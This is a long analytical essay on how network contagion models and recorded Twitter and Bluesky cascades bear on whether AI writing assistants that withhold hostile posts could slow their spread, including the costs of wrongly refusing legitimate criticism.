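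In Ruan and colleagues' model, new starters appear continually because every unblocked person has a small chance of sharing spontaneously at each time step. However many people are blocked, everyone else eventually shares, so blocking can only slow the spread. They examined a network with z = 7, a threshold of 0.2 and a 0.0005 chance of spontaneous sharing per step, where no single starter could set off a global cascade even without blocking.

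When few people were blocked, spontaneous shares combined to push others over their thresholds, and the post then spread rapidly. As r approached 0.7, too few people had enough unblocked contacts for this to happen, and sharing continued at little more than the spontaneous rate. This slowdown began well before r reached 0.857, the point at which the network of unblocked people breaks into pieces.

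The model has no time limit, and a share counts forever. Real posts lose their audience over time, so a cascade that would need weeks to reach everyone may reach very few people. Slowing a cascade may therefore limit its reach more in practice than in the model, but in this example slowing it required restraint by about 70% of people.

### Silence and departure

In a model with fractional thresholds, a person who stays silent and a person who leaves the network have opposite effects. Suppose people have 6.5 contacts on average and a threshold of 0.2. R is then 0.73, so one starter can't set off a global cascade. If a random 23% of people stay silent, becoming blocked nodes, R falls to 0.56.

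If the same 23% leave instead, the average number of contacts falls to 5 and R rises to 1.33. A global cascade becomes possible, even though fewer people remain and none of them has changed their mind. Someone with six contacts needed two of them to share, but if one of the six leaves, a single sharing contact is enough. Global cascades become possible once about 12% of people leave.

When an assistant declines to pass on an attack, its user stays in the network as a silent contact. This is better than calm users leaving a hostile forum in disgust, which would make the remaining members easier to prompt into sharing. The example removes people at random, so it doesn't apply to banning the people who start hostile cascades.

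Silence has this extra effect only if people notice it. Macy and Evtushenko distinguish relative thresholds, where people who don't take part discourage others from joining, from absolute thresholds, where only the number of participants matters. If Eva waits for two contacts to share and doesn't care how many others stay quiet, it makes no difference whether Cleo is silent or absent. Social media feeds usually show shares but not decisions against sharing, which favours absolute thresholds. In a group chat of eight people, it is much easier to notice that six stayed silent after an insult.

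### Wide bridges and long ties

With an absolute threshold of two, a post cannot spread if no two sharers have a contact in common. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018) summarises an influential argument that Damon Centola and Michael Macy built on this point in 2007. A single tie between distant groups can carry news or a disease, but a complex contagion, meaning behaviour that needs support from several people, requires a wide bridge. This is a set of ties through which people in one group can reinforce each other's influence on someone in the next. Random networks have many long ties but "too few wide bridges", which can stop a complex contagion entirely.

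Suppose that people stand in a circle, each with ties to the two nearest people on either side, and that each person shares a post once two of their contacts have. If two people next to each other share a post, the next person along has ties to both and shares it too, so the post travels round the circle. If one person ahead of it refrains, the person just beyond has only one contact who has shared it, and the post stops in that direction.

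If people shared after just one contact had shared, the post would get past a single person who refrains and stop only at two such people side by side. When a random 10% of people in a large ring refrain, the post reaches an average of nine sharers in each direction if the threshold is two contacts, but 99 if it is one. The ring with a threshold of two is the closest any of these models comes to a literal firebreak.

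Restraint has less of an advantage when more ties connect neighboring parts of the network. If everyone has ties to the three nearest people on either side, a post can get past one person who doesn't share it, even when others share only after two of their contacts have.

Clustered networks, in which a person's contacts tend to know one another, also sustain cascades at thresholds that would stop them in random networks. *Cascade Dynamics of Multiplex Propagation* gives a critical threshold of 3/8 for a grid in which everyone has eight neighbours. Singh and colleagues put the limit for a sparse random network at one divided by the average number of contacts, or about 1/8 when that average is eight. In their simulations on a friendship network of 921 high-school pupils, cascades were larger and more likely than when the ties were randomly rearranged and each pupil kept the same number of friends.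 The table of blocked fractions assumes random ties, so it probably understates the restraint needed in a close-knit community.

The strongest objection to these results is that real thresholds are soft, so people sometimes share after seeing only one contact share. In the ring, the person beyond a restraining neighbour still has one sharing contact. If that person has even a small chance of sharing in each period, the gap delays the post instead of stopping it.

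Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) showed in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* that long ties can speed up spread when thresholds are soft. They started with a ring of n people like the one above, where the post takes about n/2 steps to reach everyone, and replaced each person's more distant ring ties with random ones. If a person with only one contact who has shared the post will share it with probability q in each step, the time falls to roughly √n/q, ignoring slowly growing factors. Long ties therefore speed up the spread in a large network when q is well above 1/√n. In simulations with 1,000 people, a q of just 0.0074 was enough.

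Once the post has spread along a stretch of the ring, two long ties from that stretch sometimes lead to the same distant person. Together they form a bridge wide enough for a threshold of two, and a new outbreak begins there. Replacing only a few ties slows the spread, because it damages local bridges without adding enough long ties to make up for the loss. In further simulations on hundreds of real social networks, random rewiring sped up the spread. Eckles and colleagues also note that even studies reporting complex contagion find a substantial chance of adoption after a single exposure.

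In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) replaced the strict threshold with a model in which each exposure leads a person to adopt a behaviour with some probability below the threshold and a higher probability above it. Clustered ties provide more reinforcement, while random ties reach more new people. Under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks outperformed random ones by at least 5% in only 22% of the combinations of probabilities they examined. Clustering helped mainly when adoption was rare below the threshold and nearly certain above it.

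If thresholds are soft, assistants can't rely on narrow bridges between communities to contain a hostile post, and their effect is more like that of restraint in a branching process. The size of the effect depends on how much a second contact's sharing adds to the influence of the first. Records of real cascades are needed to determine whether hostile content spreads this way.

### Changing a convention is a different problem

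Research on committed minorities also produces critical percentages, which people can easily mistake for the size of minority that a firebreak needs. This research examines when a few participants who never give up one option can convert a group that has settled on another, such as a different name for the same object. It includes Xie and colleagues' *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011), a 2018 experiment by Centola and colleagues, and more recent work with populations of language models.

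Singh and colleagues explain how models of committed minorities differ from threshold models of spread. In models of committed minorities, people can switch back and forth between opinions with almost no difficulty, and the same rule governs a change in either direction. The committed participants sway the group because they are the only ones who never switch. In a threshold model, people can go from not having acted to having acted, but not back.

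A restraining node also works differently from a committed participant. Cleo's assistant only withholds one of the shares that might have moved Eva; it doesn't promote a rival message or try to convert her. A committed minority could persuade a group to stop admiring insults even where restraint fails. But a cascade can also die out without anyone changing their views, so restraint could work where persuasion doesn't. The critical percentage for a committed minority therefore can't replace the blocked fraction in the table.

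In a hostile cascade, people who keep posting attacks whatever their contacts do may most resemble a committed minority. In Ruan and colleagues' model, they would belong to the steady supply of starters that blocking can slow but not stop.

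## Which people's restraint matters most

In the ten-person network, Cleo's restraint removed five shares and Ben's removed one. The difference can be far greater in larger networks, because a few people may have many times as many contacts as everyone else. The effect of a given amount of restraint then depends largely on whether those few people hold back.

### Why random blocking fails

Network researchers call the number of contacts a person has their degree, and they call people with very high degrees hubs. A hub with 100 contacts is 100 times as likely to receive a post as someone with one contact, and can pass it on to 100 times as many people. A person's contribution to spread therefore grows roughly with the square of their degree.

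Suppose a post passes along each tie with probability λ. If z is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees, then

R = λ(⟨k²⟩/z − 1).

We subtract 1 because one of each person's ties leads back to whoever sent them the post. Blocking a random fraction g of people multiplies R by 1 − g, so g must exceed 1 − 1/R to end large cascades, as before. *Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) derives the threshold as g = 1 − z/(λ⟨k²⟩). This formula doesn't subtract the tie back to the sender because people in the paper's model can catch an infection repeatedly.

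Two networks can both average six contacts per person, with λ at 0.3, and need very different amounts of blocking. If everyone has exactly six contacts, R is 1.5, and random blocking has to cover 33% of people to stop a cascade. If 98% of people have four contacts and 2% have 104, the average squared degree rises from 36 to 232, R rises to 11.3, and random blocking has to cover 91%. Blocking half the people at random in the second network leaves half the hubs free to share, which is more than enough to keep a cascade going.

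If only the hubs hold back, who are 2% of people, the content can spread only through people with four contacts each, and it stops at the hubs, where about 35% of all ties lead. R falls to 0.59, which is lower than when a random 90% of people hold back.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the same contrast in simulated networks of up to a million nodes, with an average degree of six. In a fairly even network, the infection died out once about 38% of nodes were immune, whether they were chosen at random or by degree. They also tested a scale-free network, which has no typical degree and a few very large hubs. In such networks ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing as the network grows, so in the limit random immunization works only if it covers everyone. Immunizing the best-connected nodes first ended the infection once about 16% of nodes were immune. Their approximate formula for this targeted threshold, exp(−2/(mλ)),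 where m is the smallest degree in the network, gives only 7% for the same settings, so it is a better guide to the size of the advantage than to the exact percentage.

These results assume that a hub is as likely as anyone else to pass on a given post. But limited attention may make hubs proportionally less likely to share each post, as in the model that fitted Gleeson and colleagues' Twitter data better. In that case, the squared term disappears from R, and random blocking works about as well on the uneven network as on the even one. Hubs would still be the best people to block, since the 2% in the example would account for about 41% of R.

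Following is also one-way on many platforms. A celebrity who has a million followers and follows nobody can start a huge cascade but rarely relays one. The people who matter most as relays both follow many accounts and have many followers.

### Finding hubs without a map

Choosing whom to block by degree requires knowing how many contacts everyone has. In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003) proposed a method that avoids this, called acquaintance immunization. Randomly chosen people each name a random contact, and the contact is immunized instead of the person who named them.

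This works because of the friendship paradox, the finding that, on average, people's friends have more friends than they do. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, explain that this happens because people with many contacts appear on many other people's lists. The person at the end of a random tie has an average degree (number of contacts) of z + σ²/z, where z is the mean degree in the network and σ² is the variance of the degrees. In the uneven example network, this comes to 38.7 contacts, compared with six for the average person. A randomly chosen person has a 2% chance of being a hub, but a contact they name has a 35% chance.

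Applying Cohen and colleagues' equations to that network shows how much of the advantage survives.

| Whom restraint covers | Share of people needed to end large cascades |
|---|---|
| Random people | 91% |
| Random contacts of random people | 13% |
| Hubs first | just under 2% |

Cohen and colleagues found that acquaintance immunization lowered the threshold from nearly 100% to about 25% in the scale-free networks they studied. In one of those networks, however, the number of requests for a name had to equal about 81% of the population, because many people repeated a name or named someone without unusually many contacts. Asking each person for more than one contact roughly halved the number of people to approach. Immunizing only those whom at least two people had named lowered the threshold further. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) described another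 method based on local information that worked nearly as well as full targeting.

Degree isn't always the best criterion, even for simple contagion. In a tightly knit group, a post that one member withholds usually reaches the others by another route, as it did when Eva followed both Dev and Cleo. *Global efficiency of local immunization on complex networks* (2012) found that removing people deep inside a dense core had little effect for this reason. As infections became more contagious, immunizing people who belonged to several communities increasingly outperformed immunizing those with the most contacts.

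### Groups, changing contacts and late starts

People also meet hostile content in group chats and comment threads, where membership changes and several others may be joining in at once. *Immunization on Temporal Higher-Order Networks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a contagion in which pairs and trios form and dissolve at every step. A member of a trio faces an extra risk of infection when both others are infected.

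In this model, the amount of immunization needed depends on when it starts. While infections are rare, two infected people seldom end up in the same trio, so spread depends on pairs. Once infections are common, trios help sustain them. With 33% of people immune, the contagion either died out or persisted depending on how many were infected when immunization began. It was better to immunize people with many one-to-one contacts early on and people in many trios later. Han and colleagues found the same reversal when they used records of real face-to-face contacts.

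Asking a sample of people to name contacts also worked here. At low prevalence, it worked best to ask for someone they often met one-to-one, and at high prevalence, for someone they often met in a group of three.

In *Influential groups for seeding and sustaining nonlinear contagion in heterogeneous hypergraphs*, St-Onge, Iacopini and colleagues (2021) studied groups of any size. They made the risk to each uninfected member proportional to i^ν, where i is the number of infected members. If ν is 2, three infected members have nine times the effect of one. When ν was high enough, infecting members of well-chosen groups together started a contagion more effectively than infecting the individuals who belonged to the most groups. Under some conditions, only the largest groups sustained the contagion.

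In both models, people recover and can catch the contagion again, so the models describe a recurring habit of abuse better than the cascade from one post. Restraint by several members of one large, hostile group could matter more in stopping such a habit than restraint by the same number of popular people scattered across the network. Stopping the abuse would also take less restraint before it became routine than afterwards.

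### Thresholds protect hubs

When people share only after a certain fraction of their contacts have shared, hubs (people with many contacts) are hard to prompt into sharing. In Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal's equation for R, a person with k contacts counts in proportion to k(k − 1) times the probability that one sharing contact is enough to make them share. At a threshold of 0.2, a person with two contacts has a weight of 2, and a person with five has a weight of 20. A person with 50 contacts has a weight of zero, because ten of those contacts would have to share first.

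In the random network with an average of five contacts per person, R was 1.33, and random blocking had to cover 25% of people to bring it down to 1. About 38% of people in this network have more than five contacts, and blocking all of them leaves R at 1.33. The cascade would be smaller because they wouldn't share the post, but it could still take off among everyone else. Blocking 8% of the population, made up of just under half of the people with exactly five contacts, brings R down to 1.

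Singh, Chandrasekar and Senthilkumar (2024) reached a similar result in *Streamlined approach to mitigation of cascading failure in complex networks* for networks whose nodes fail when too few of their neighbours still work. Nodes with few neighbours failed easily but caused little further damage, and the best-connected nodes rarely failed early. Protecting fragile nodes with a medium number of neighbours saved the network more often than protecting the same number of random nodes, best-connected nodes or least-connected nodes.

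Hubs can act as firebreaks. Gray, Mitchell and Roughan (2018), in *Super-blockers and the Effect of Network Structure on Information Cascades*, simulated a threshold of 0.18 on networks of 10,000 people and found that hubs made global cascades from random starters rarer. But a cascade was more likely to spread widely if a hub started it. *Degree Correlations Amplify the Growth of Cascades in Networks* (2018) also found that hubs usually start the largest cascades, except in networks where people have a very strong tendency to link to others of similar degree or to others of very different degree. So under fractional thresholds, a popular user's assistant matters much more when that user is writing the opening post than when they are deciding whether to join in.

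This protection depends on people responding to the fraction of their contacts who have shared a post, rather than the number. Suppose 5% of people, scattered at random, have shared it. If others share it once 20% of their contacts have, about 9% of people with ten contacts would share it, and almost nobody with 100 contacts would. If they share it once two contacts have, about 9% of people with ten contacts still would, but so would 96% of those with 100. An absolute threshold like this is more plausible in social media feeds than in small chats, and it again makes hubs some of the first people whose restraint is needed.

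Even with absolute thresholds, the number of contacts a person has can be a poor guide to their influence, because a contagion that needs reinforcement travels over wide bridges. *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions* (Guilbeault and Centola, 2021) introduces complex centrality, a measure based on how far a contagion can travel from a person's neighbourhood along such bridges. Guilbeault and Centola simulated contagions with thresholds of two to six contacts on the friendship networks of 74 groups of American adolescents. Contagions that started from the person with the highest complex centrality and some of that person's friends reached more adopters than those that started from the people who ranked highest on degree or on four other standard measures. The study tested where to start a contagion, so its results may not identify the best people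 to block.

Choosing whom to restrain requires knowing how people respond to repeated exposure as well as who is connected to whom. A list of the most-followed accounts is useful for stopping simple contagion, in which one exposure can be enough for someone to pass content on, but it can be nearly useless for stopping complex contagion, in which people usually need to see the content from several others first.

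### When restraining people mostly know each other

Random blocking also assumes that the people who abstain are well mixed with everyone else. Suppose R is 1.5 and 40% of people abstain. If they are spread at random, R falls to 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and cascades die out.

Suppose instead that the 40% form their own community, and that the other 60% have 90% of their ties with one another. Each share among the 60% still causes 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 further shares. Large cascades remain possible, and on the Poisson assumption each reaches about 47% of the people who don't abstain, or 28% of the population, compared with 58% of the population without any restraint. The 40% have calmed their own community, which was not the source of the problem. They have also removed some of their neighbours' shares, but most of the firebreak effect is lost.

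Hiraoka, Rizi and colleagues (2021), in *Herd Immunity and Epidemic Size in Networks with Vaccination Homophily*, worked out the general rule for vaccines. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to be connected. Their index h is 0 when vaccinated and unvaccinated people mix at random and 1 when the two groups have no ties between them. If both groups have the same average number of contacts, a perfect vaccine has to reach a fraction

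(1 − 1/R)/(1 − h)

of the population. If h is 1/R or more, no coverage short of 100% is enough.

In the example with 40% abstaining, h is 0.75, which is above 1/1.5, or 0.67, so persuading more people to abstain would never end large cascades if the clustering stayed that strong. Much weaker clustering would still allow large cascades with 40% abstaining. With random mixing, the other 60% would have 60% of their ties among themselves, and R among them exceeds 1 once that share passes 67%.

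Simulations with more realistic populations give similar results. *Propagation of epidemics in a polarized society* (2022) compared epidemics in which 80% of people had a vaccine that was 80% effective against infection. With the same number of doses, the epidemic was significantly different when unvaccinated people clustered together. *Impact of homophily in adherence to anti-epidemic measures on the spread* (2025) describes earlier work by Salathé and Bonhoeffer, who found that clustered opinions about vaccination can greatly change the size of an outbreak even when total coverage stays the same.

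Clustering has a more complicated effect when protection is unreliable, as it would be with assistants that sometimes comply. Hiraoka and colleagues examined a vaccine that was 75% effective, with 80% coverage and an R of 3. The epidemic reached between 13% and 24% of the population depending on h, and was largest when h was about 0.62. Moderate clustering let the infection grow among unvaccinated people and spill over to vaccinated ones, while stronger clustering reduced the spillover.

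Vaccination is a closer comparison for AI assistants than contact-tracing apps, although people also choose whether to install the apps. Tracing needs the app at both ends of a contact, so clustering among users can help by making such pairs more common. *The impact of homophily on digital proximity tracing* (2021) notes that app adoption varied with age, income and nationality, so a user's contacts were much more likely than other people to have the app. More mixing between users and non-users did not steadily raise or lower R. *Epidemic Spreading and Digital Contact Tracing* (2021) likewise found that an intermediate level of homophily could work best. An assistant can withhold a post whether or not the recipient has an assistant, so it does not benefit from clustering in this way.

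### Assistants that people choose for themselves

No planner decides who uses an assistant. If people adopted assistants for reasons unrelated to their contacts or their attitude to hostile content, adoption would resemble random immunisation. Preinstalled assistants might come close to this. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani pointed out that wide use of antivirus software had not been enough to stop computer viruses. Protection was available within days or weeks of the first report of a virus, yet outbreaks lasted 10 to 14 months on average. They concluded that securing the internet would take an organisation able to protect selected, heavily used sites, and they could not see how one would operate on such a decentralised network.

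Spreading assistants through friends' recommendations would partly resemble acquaintance immunization. If each user invited one random contact, popular people would receive the most invitations. But people don't choose whom to invite at random, and a chain of invitations among like-minded friends builds the kind of community that weakens restraint. *Overcoming vaccine hesitancy by multiplex social network targeting* (Fügenschuh and Fu, 2023) simulated 2,500 people, 10% of whom started as vaccine supporters and could persuade others. Supporters at the hubs of the opinion network reduced the epidemic most. When well-connected supporters belonged to one like-minded community, they did about as well as randomly placed ones, or worse.

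AI assistants would limit the spread of hostile content most if people with large audiences used them heavily. Bianconi (2020), in *A message-passing approach to epidemic tracing and mitigation with apps*, found that contact-tracing apps raised the epidemic threshold most when people with many contacts were the preferred adopters. Public figures and organisations that post all day may well have more use for a drafting tool than people with few contacts.

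Voluntary restraint by hubs can fail if even a few of them opt out, though. In the uneven example network, restraint by every hub brought R down to 0.59. If one hub in ten keeps sharing and nobody else restrains, R is about 1.66. Keeping R below 1 requires restraint from about 96% of the hubs, and a hub who built an audience on hostile posts has a clear reason to choose an assistant that doesn't refuse to help with them. How much such people matter depends on how concentrated hostile sharing is, which would have to be measured in recorded cascades.

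An assistant could instead refuse borderline requests more often for users with large audiences, since one with access to a user's account can often see the number of followers. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed an equivalent rule, called proportional immunization, which immunizes a fraction 1 − 1/(λk) of the people with k contacts. In the example network, this rule would stop about 17% of hostile shares by people with four contacts and 97% of those by hubs. Restraint equivalent to blocking 18% of people, instead of 91%, would then be enough to end large cascades.

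There is a reasonable case for a stricter rule for users with large audiences, because the same insult does more damage when more people see it. But the rule's mistakes also do more damage with a larger audience. In this example, if an assistant wrongly withholds a fair but angry complaint from a user with four contacts, it prevents about one direct share on average. The same mistake with a hub prevents about 31. Campaigners, journalists and opposition politicians often have large audiences, and angry criticism is part of their work, so most of the legitimate speech blocked by a stricter rule would be speech that holds powerful people to account.

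Treating users differently according to their influence would also mean that two people could ask for the same sentence and get different answers because one of them is popular, perhaps without either knowing why. Follower counts are often public, but thresholds and groups make them a poor measure of influence, and a better measure would require an assistant to examine its user's contacts and private group memberships. Cohen and colleagues raised a related concern about their own scheme and suggested immunizing some people at random and ignoring some of the names given, partly to protect privacy.

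A less objectionable design would use one definition of hostile content for everyone but apply it more carefully to posts that more people will see. An assistant could check a draft twice if it will go to 100,000 followers, and ask the user about context before refusing. That would catch more of the hostile posts that contribute most to the spread, without narrowing what popular users may say. It would work only as well as the assistant could tell an attack from a complaint, and it would do nothing about popular users who post without an assistant.

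## What recorded cascades of hostile content look like

Most online posts are barely shared, and the popular ones usually spread through a few accounts with large audiences. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) traced news stories, videos, pictures and petitions through about 1.2 billion Twitter posts from 2011 and 2012. The average cascade contained 1.3 posts, including the original. One in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and roughly one in 100,000 reached 1,000. A 2012 study by Goel and others also found that most cascades were tiny, but it covered only about a million stories and videos, too few to include many large cascades.

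About 99% of the posts were either opening posts or direct reshares of them. For every 100 opening posts there were about 30 reshares, and only about one of these was a reshare of another reshare. The average reshare caused about 0.04 others, so withholding a random reshare of a random link would have prevented almost no further reshares.

Large cascades are more relevant to a firebreak, and Goel and colleagues examined about 220,000 with at least 100 posts. Some were nearly pure stars, some were long branching trees, and many combined the two. Structural virality, the average distance between posts in a cascade, is about 2 for a star. Even among picture and video cascades of 10,000 posts or more, the median was below 3. Petitions were more tree-like, with a median between 7 and 8, perhaps because few accounts with huge audiences promote them. Larger cascades were hardly more tree-like than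 smaller ones, so a post that has "gone viral" has usually spread through a big broadcast rather than a long chain of shares.

### Hateful users and hateful posts

In *Spread of hate speech in online social media* (2018), Mathew, Dutt and colleagues studied 341,000 users and 21 million posts on Gab, a social network with very loose moderation. Posts by hateful users spread farther, wider and faster than posts by other users. The hateful users were also more popular and more closely connected to one another.

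Mathew and colleagues compared users, and hateful users also post about other things. According to *Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* (2023), hateful users' non-hateful posts were more likely to form large cascades than their hateful ones, on both Gab and Twitter. Much of the advantage that Mathew and colleagues found may therefore come from the audience these users have for anything they post. If assistants stopped all of these users' hateful posts, the users would still have that audience.

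Cascade size complicates comparisons too, because a cascade with more shares has more chances to become deep and broad. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed Twitter data in which false news had seemed to spread differently from true news. When they compared cascades of equal size, the differences in shape almost disappeared. Stanford News (2021) explained that if a true story and a false story had each reached 100 people, it was impossible to tell them apart by their cascades. Cascades of pictures, videos, news and petitions still differed from one another after matching for size.

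Juul and Ugander's results suggest that false news spreads in much the same way as true news but is more infectious. If that is also true of hostile content, "farther, wider and faster" may describe a single difference, a higher R, which restraint would reduce.

### Seven cascades on Bluesky

Huang compared hostile cascades on Bluesky with a harmless one of similar size. The study began with the 2,000 most-reposted English-language posts from 1 January to 12 April 2026. Screening by two language models for hate speech left 12 posts, and manual inspection of those identified three clear cases and three borderline ones. The clear cases were coded posts about trans people, Muslims and diversity programmes. Huang later added the borderline posts, which were more openly confrontational, to test whether the first findings held.

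| Opening post | Size of tree | Depth | Reposts direct from opening post | Reposters hostile to the target group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-trans, coded | 2,241 | 6 | 84% | 97.8% |
| Anti-Muslim, coded | 2,714 | 4 | 93% | 99.7% |
| Anti-diversity, coded | 2,929 | 5 | 88% | 97.4% |
| Anti-trans, explicit | 2,378 | 24 | 18% | 0.9% |
| Anti-Muslim, explicit | 2,297 | 38 | 44% | 17.8% |
| Antisemitic, explicit | 1,512 | 35 | 43% | 20.4% |
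| Entertainment, harmless | 3,919 | 40 | 26% | 0% |

The coded cascades were star-like, while the explicit ones were tree-like and resembled the harmless one. Almost everyone who reposted the coded posts was hostile to the group the posts targeted. But of the 2,536 people who reposted the explicit anti-trans post, 55% supported trans people and only 23 were hostile to them. Many people apparently reposted the explicit posts to condemn them.

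A repost that condemns an attack still shows the attack to new readers, but an assistant that refused to help with such reposts would obstruct people who are defending the target. If assistants had restrained only the hostile reposters of the explicit anti-trans post, they could have prevented at most 23 reposts, plus any that depended on them.

The contrast between coded and explicit posts is a hypothesis based on six cases. Huang proposed it after most of the original findings did not hold in the three added cascades. The sample contains only very popular posts from one platform, with a single harmless cascade for comparison. A language model inferred the reposters' attitudes from their profiles and recent posts.

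### How much of the star is real

Bluesky's records don't show where a user came across a post, so Huang had to infer the trees. Huang placed each repost under the most recent earlier reposter whom the user followed. If the user followed none of them, Huang attached the repost directly to the opening post. Someone who found the post through a recommended feed or a search therefore counts as a direct reposter, which makes a cascade look more like a star.

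This probably happened often. Huang calculated what share of each post's actual reposters it could have reached through follower ties if everyone who received it had reposted it. The share was 8%, 15% and 24% for the coded posts and 87% for the harmless post. So at least 72% of the "direct" reposts in each coded cascade, and at least 90% in the anti-trans one, came from people who didn't follow the author.

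Huang suggests that recommended feeds carried the coded posts to most of these people. If a feed favours posts that already have many reposts, each withheld repost also makes strangers slightly less likely to see the post. The tree can't show this dependence, so withholding one repost in an apparent star might prevent others too.

Goel and colleagues instead counted a user as the start of a new cascade when that user followed nobody who had already posted the item. Their rule would have split each coded Bluesky cascade into more than 1,700 separate ones. Some of the difference between Twitter's tiny cascades and Bluesky's large stars could therefore come from the different counting rules.

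DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, rebuilt more than 40,000 Twitter news cascades under different assumptions and found that the assumptions drastically changed the cascades' shapes. Platforms usually credit every reshare to the original poster, so nobody can check which version is right. It is also increasingly unrealistic to assume that people share only from accounts they follow. DeVerna and colleagues cite estimates that at least half of the "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter) comes from accounts the user doesn't follow.

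### Ten per cent restraint in a star and in a chain

Suppose each person who would have reposted an item has a 10% chance of not doing so. In a pure star, 10% of the reposts disappear. In a chain, a repost d steps from the start happens only if d people in a row share the item, so it survives with probability 0.9^d. That is 59% at five steps, 8% at 24 steps and 1.5% at 40 steps.

Few reposts are many steps from the original post, so a whole cascade would lose a smaller share of its reposts than its depth suggests. The coded Bluesky cascades would lose between 11% and 16%, depending on how deep the indirect reposts were.

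Structural virality sets a minimum loss for the four tree-like cascades. Two reposts can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the opening post, so the average depth must be at least half the structural virality. Huang's figures range from 11.5 to 14.8, so the average depths are at least 5.7 to 7.4 steps. At those depths, 10% restraint would remove at least 33% of the explicit anti-trans cascade, 28% of the harmless one and 25% of each of the other two.

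These calculations assume that each person could have received the post only through the recorded path. In the harmless cascade, the average reposter followed about 32 of the others, so many people would still have received the post from someone else. The real loss in that cascade would probably be well below 28%. The same problem affects the explicit cascades to an unknown extent.

A cascade's shape also affects how much damage mistakes do. Under the same assumptions, wrongly withholding 3% of reposts in the harmless cascade would remove at least 15% of it, about as much as withholding 10% would remove from a coded hostile cascade. If these shapes are typical, assistants need to be much more accurate with harmless content than a comparison of refusal rates would suggest.

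### Huang's simulated interventions

Huang also simulated ways of limiting the cascades. A language model estimated the probability that each user would repost, given the user's profile, the text of the post and how many accounts the user followed had already reposted it. In an earlier pilot, Huang had asked the model to play the user instead, but it often refused to share hateful posts, and the simulated sharing rate was 0–5% for hateful content and 92% for harmless content.

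The intervention closest to a firebreak removed the 10% of users with the strongest record of engaging with hateful content. It reduced the two coded cascades with denser follower networks by 7.5% to 12.9%, and the harmless cascade by 5.7%. Removing a tenth of the users therefore shrank the coded cascades by roughly a tenth, even though those users were the most inclined to spread such posts.

The same intervention made the cascade larger in the sparse network of the coded anti-trans post. Huang attributes this to the fragility of a sparse network. Chance could also explain it, because follower ties connected the opening post to only 182 accounts and Huang ran each simulation just three times.

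Cutting off everything beyond the first step removed 11.7% of hateful sharing and 74% of harmless sharing, as expected from the shapes of the cascades. A six-hour delay prevented 42% of hateful sharing and 13% of harmless sharing. However, this calculation deleted every repost from the first six hours, so it assumed that the people who made those reposts would not share the post after the delay ended.

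Across 15 combinations of wording and position, warning labels enlarged the coded anti-trans cascade by 29% to 48% but barely changed the anti-Muslim one. An assistant that warns its user about a hostile post but still sends it might have a similar effect on people who want to offend.

These results do not show how real users would react. Huang told the model that hostile users with a record of engaging with hateful content repost inflammatory material 70% to 95% of the time, and that people become more likely to repost as more of the accounts they follow do so. The simulation therefore assumed some of the behaviour that determines whether an intervention works. Huang presents the results as hypotheses for platforms to test.

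### How close R is to 1

How much restraint reduces spread depends on R, the average number of further reshares each reshare produces. R excludes the opening post because that post may reach an unusually large audience. If assistants stop a random fraction e of reshares and the opening post still appears, the number of reshares falls by a fraction e/(1 − R + Re). The table applies this formula to published estimates.

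| Content | R | Fall in reshares when e = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Web links on Twitter, 2011–12 | about 0.04 | 10% |
| Links between blogs | 0.14 | 11% |
| #americafirst discussions | 0.44 | 17% |
| Irish marriage referendum tweets, 2015 | 0.46 | 17% |
| #climatescam discussions | 0.75 | 31% |
| Selected web links on Twitter, 2010 | 0.90 | 53% |
| Internet chain letters | 0.99 | 92% |

The first figure is calculated from Goel and colleagues' counts, and they also cite the estimates for blogs and chain letters. The two hashtag figures come from Schneider and Rizoiu. Gleeson and colleagues measured the referendum figure and the 0.90 for selected links. They warn that their sample of links favoured large cascades, which probably raised the link estimate. The chain-letter figure has a similar weakness, since it comes from two letters that became known because they spread so far.

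Goel and colleagues also simulated a simple contagion on a network of 25 million people with a few enormous hubs. The simulation best matched Twitter's large cascades when the chance of passing on a post, multiplied by the average number of contacts, was about 0.5. Occasional hubs were enough to produce even the largest cascades, without content that would spread explosively in an ordinary network. The simulation failed to reproduce the variety of shapes among cascades of the same size.

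The Bluesky trees give estimates of R for hostile posts in particular. Every indirect repost has another repost as its parent, so R among the reposts equals the fraction that are indirect. R was between 0.07 and 0.16 for the coded cascades. For the explicit ones it was 0.56, 0.57 and 0.82, although most of those reposters weren't hostile. These estimates depend on Huang's rule for building trees and come from posts selected for their success.

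*Universality, criticality and complexity of information propagation in social media* gives the strongest evidence that some topics are close to the critical point. The study covers about 905 million uses of hashtags and similar tags on six platforms. Nearly 20% of the tags were within 5% of the critical point, and these tags accounted for 53% of all uses. The researchers grouped uses by how close together in time they occurred, without knowing who had seen whose posts. A burst could therefore include many people reacting independently to the same news, and an assistant's restraint in one place would not affect those reactions.

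So R for hostile content could be anywhere from near zero to near 1, and it probably differs between posts. At the values measured for coded posts on Bluesky, restraint would prevent few reposts beyond those withheld. The large reductions in the table depend on the values for the selected links and the chain letters.

### One exposure or several

The same hashtag study tested whether each tag's history looked more like simple or complex contagion. Complex contagion fit about half of the tags better, including many of the most popular political ones.

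A review by Guilbeault and colleagues describes research on political hashtags in Nigeria and Russia, which concluded that reinforcement from several contacts can help political content spread. It also reports that a profile picture showing an equals sign spread on Facebook through this kind of reinforcement, known as complex contagion.

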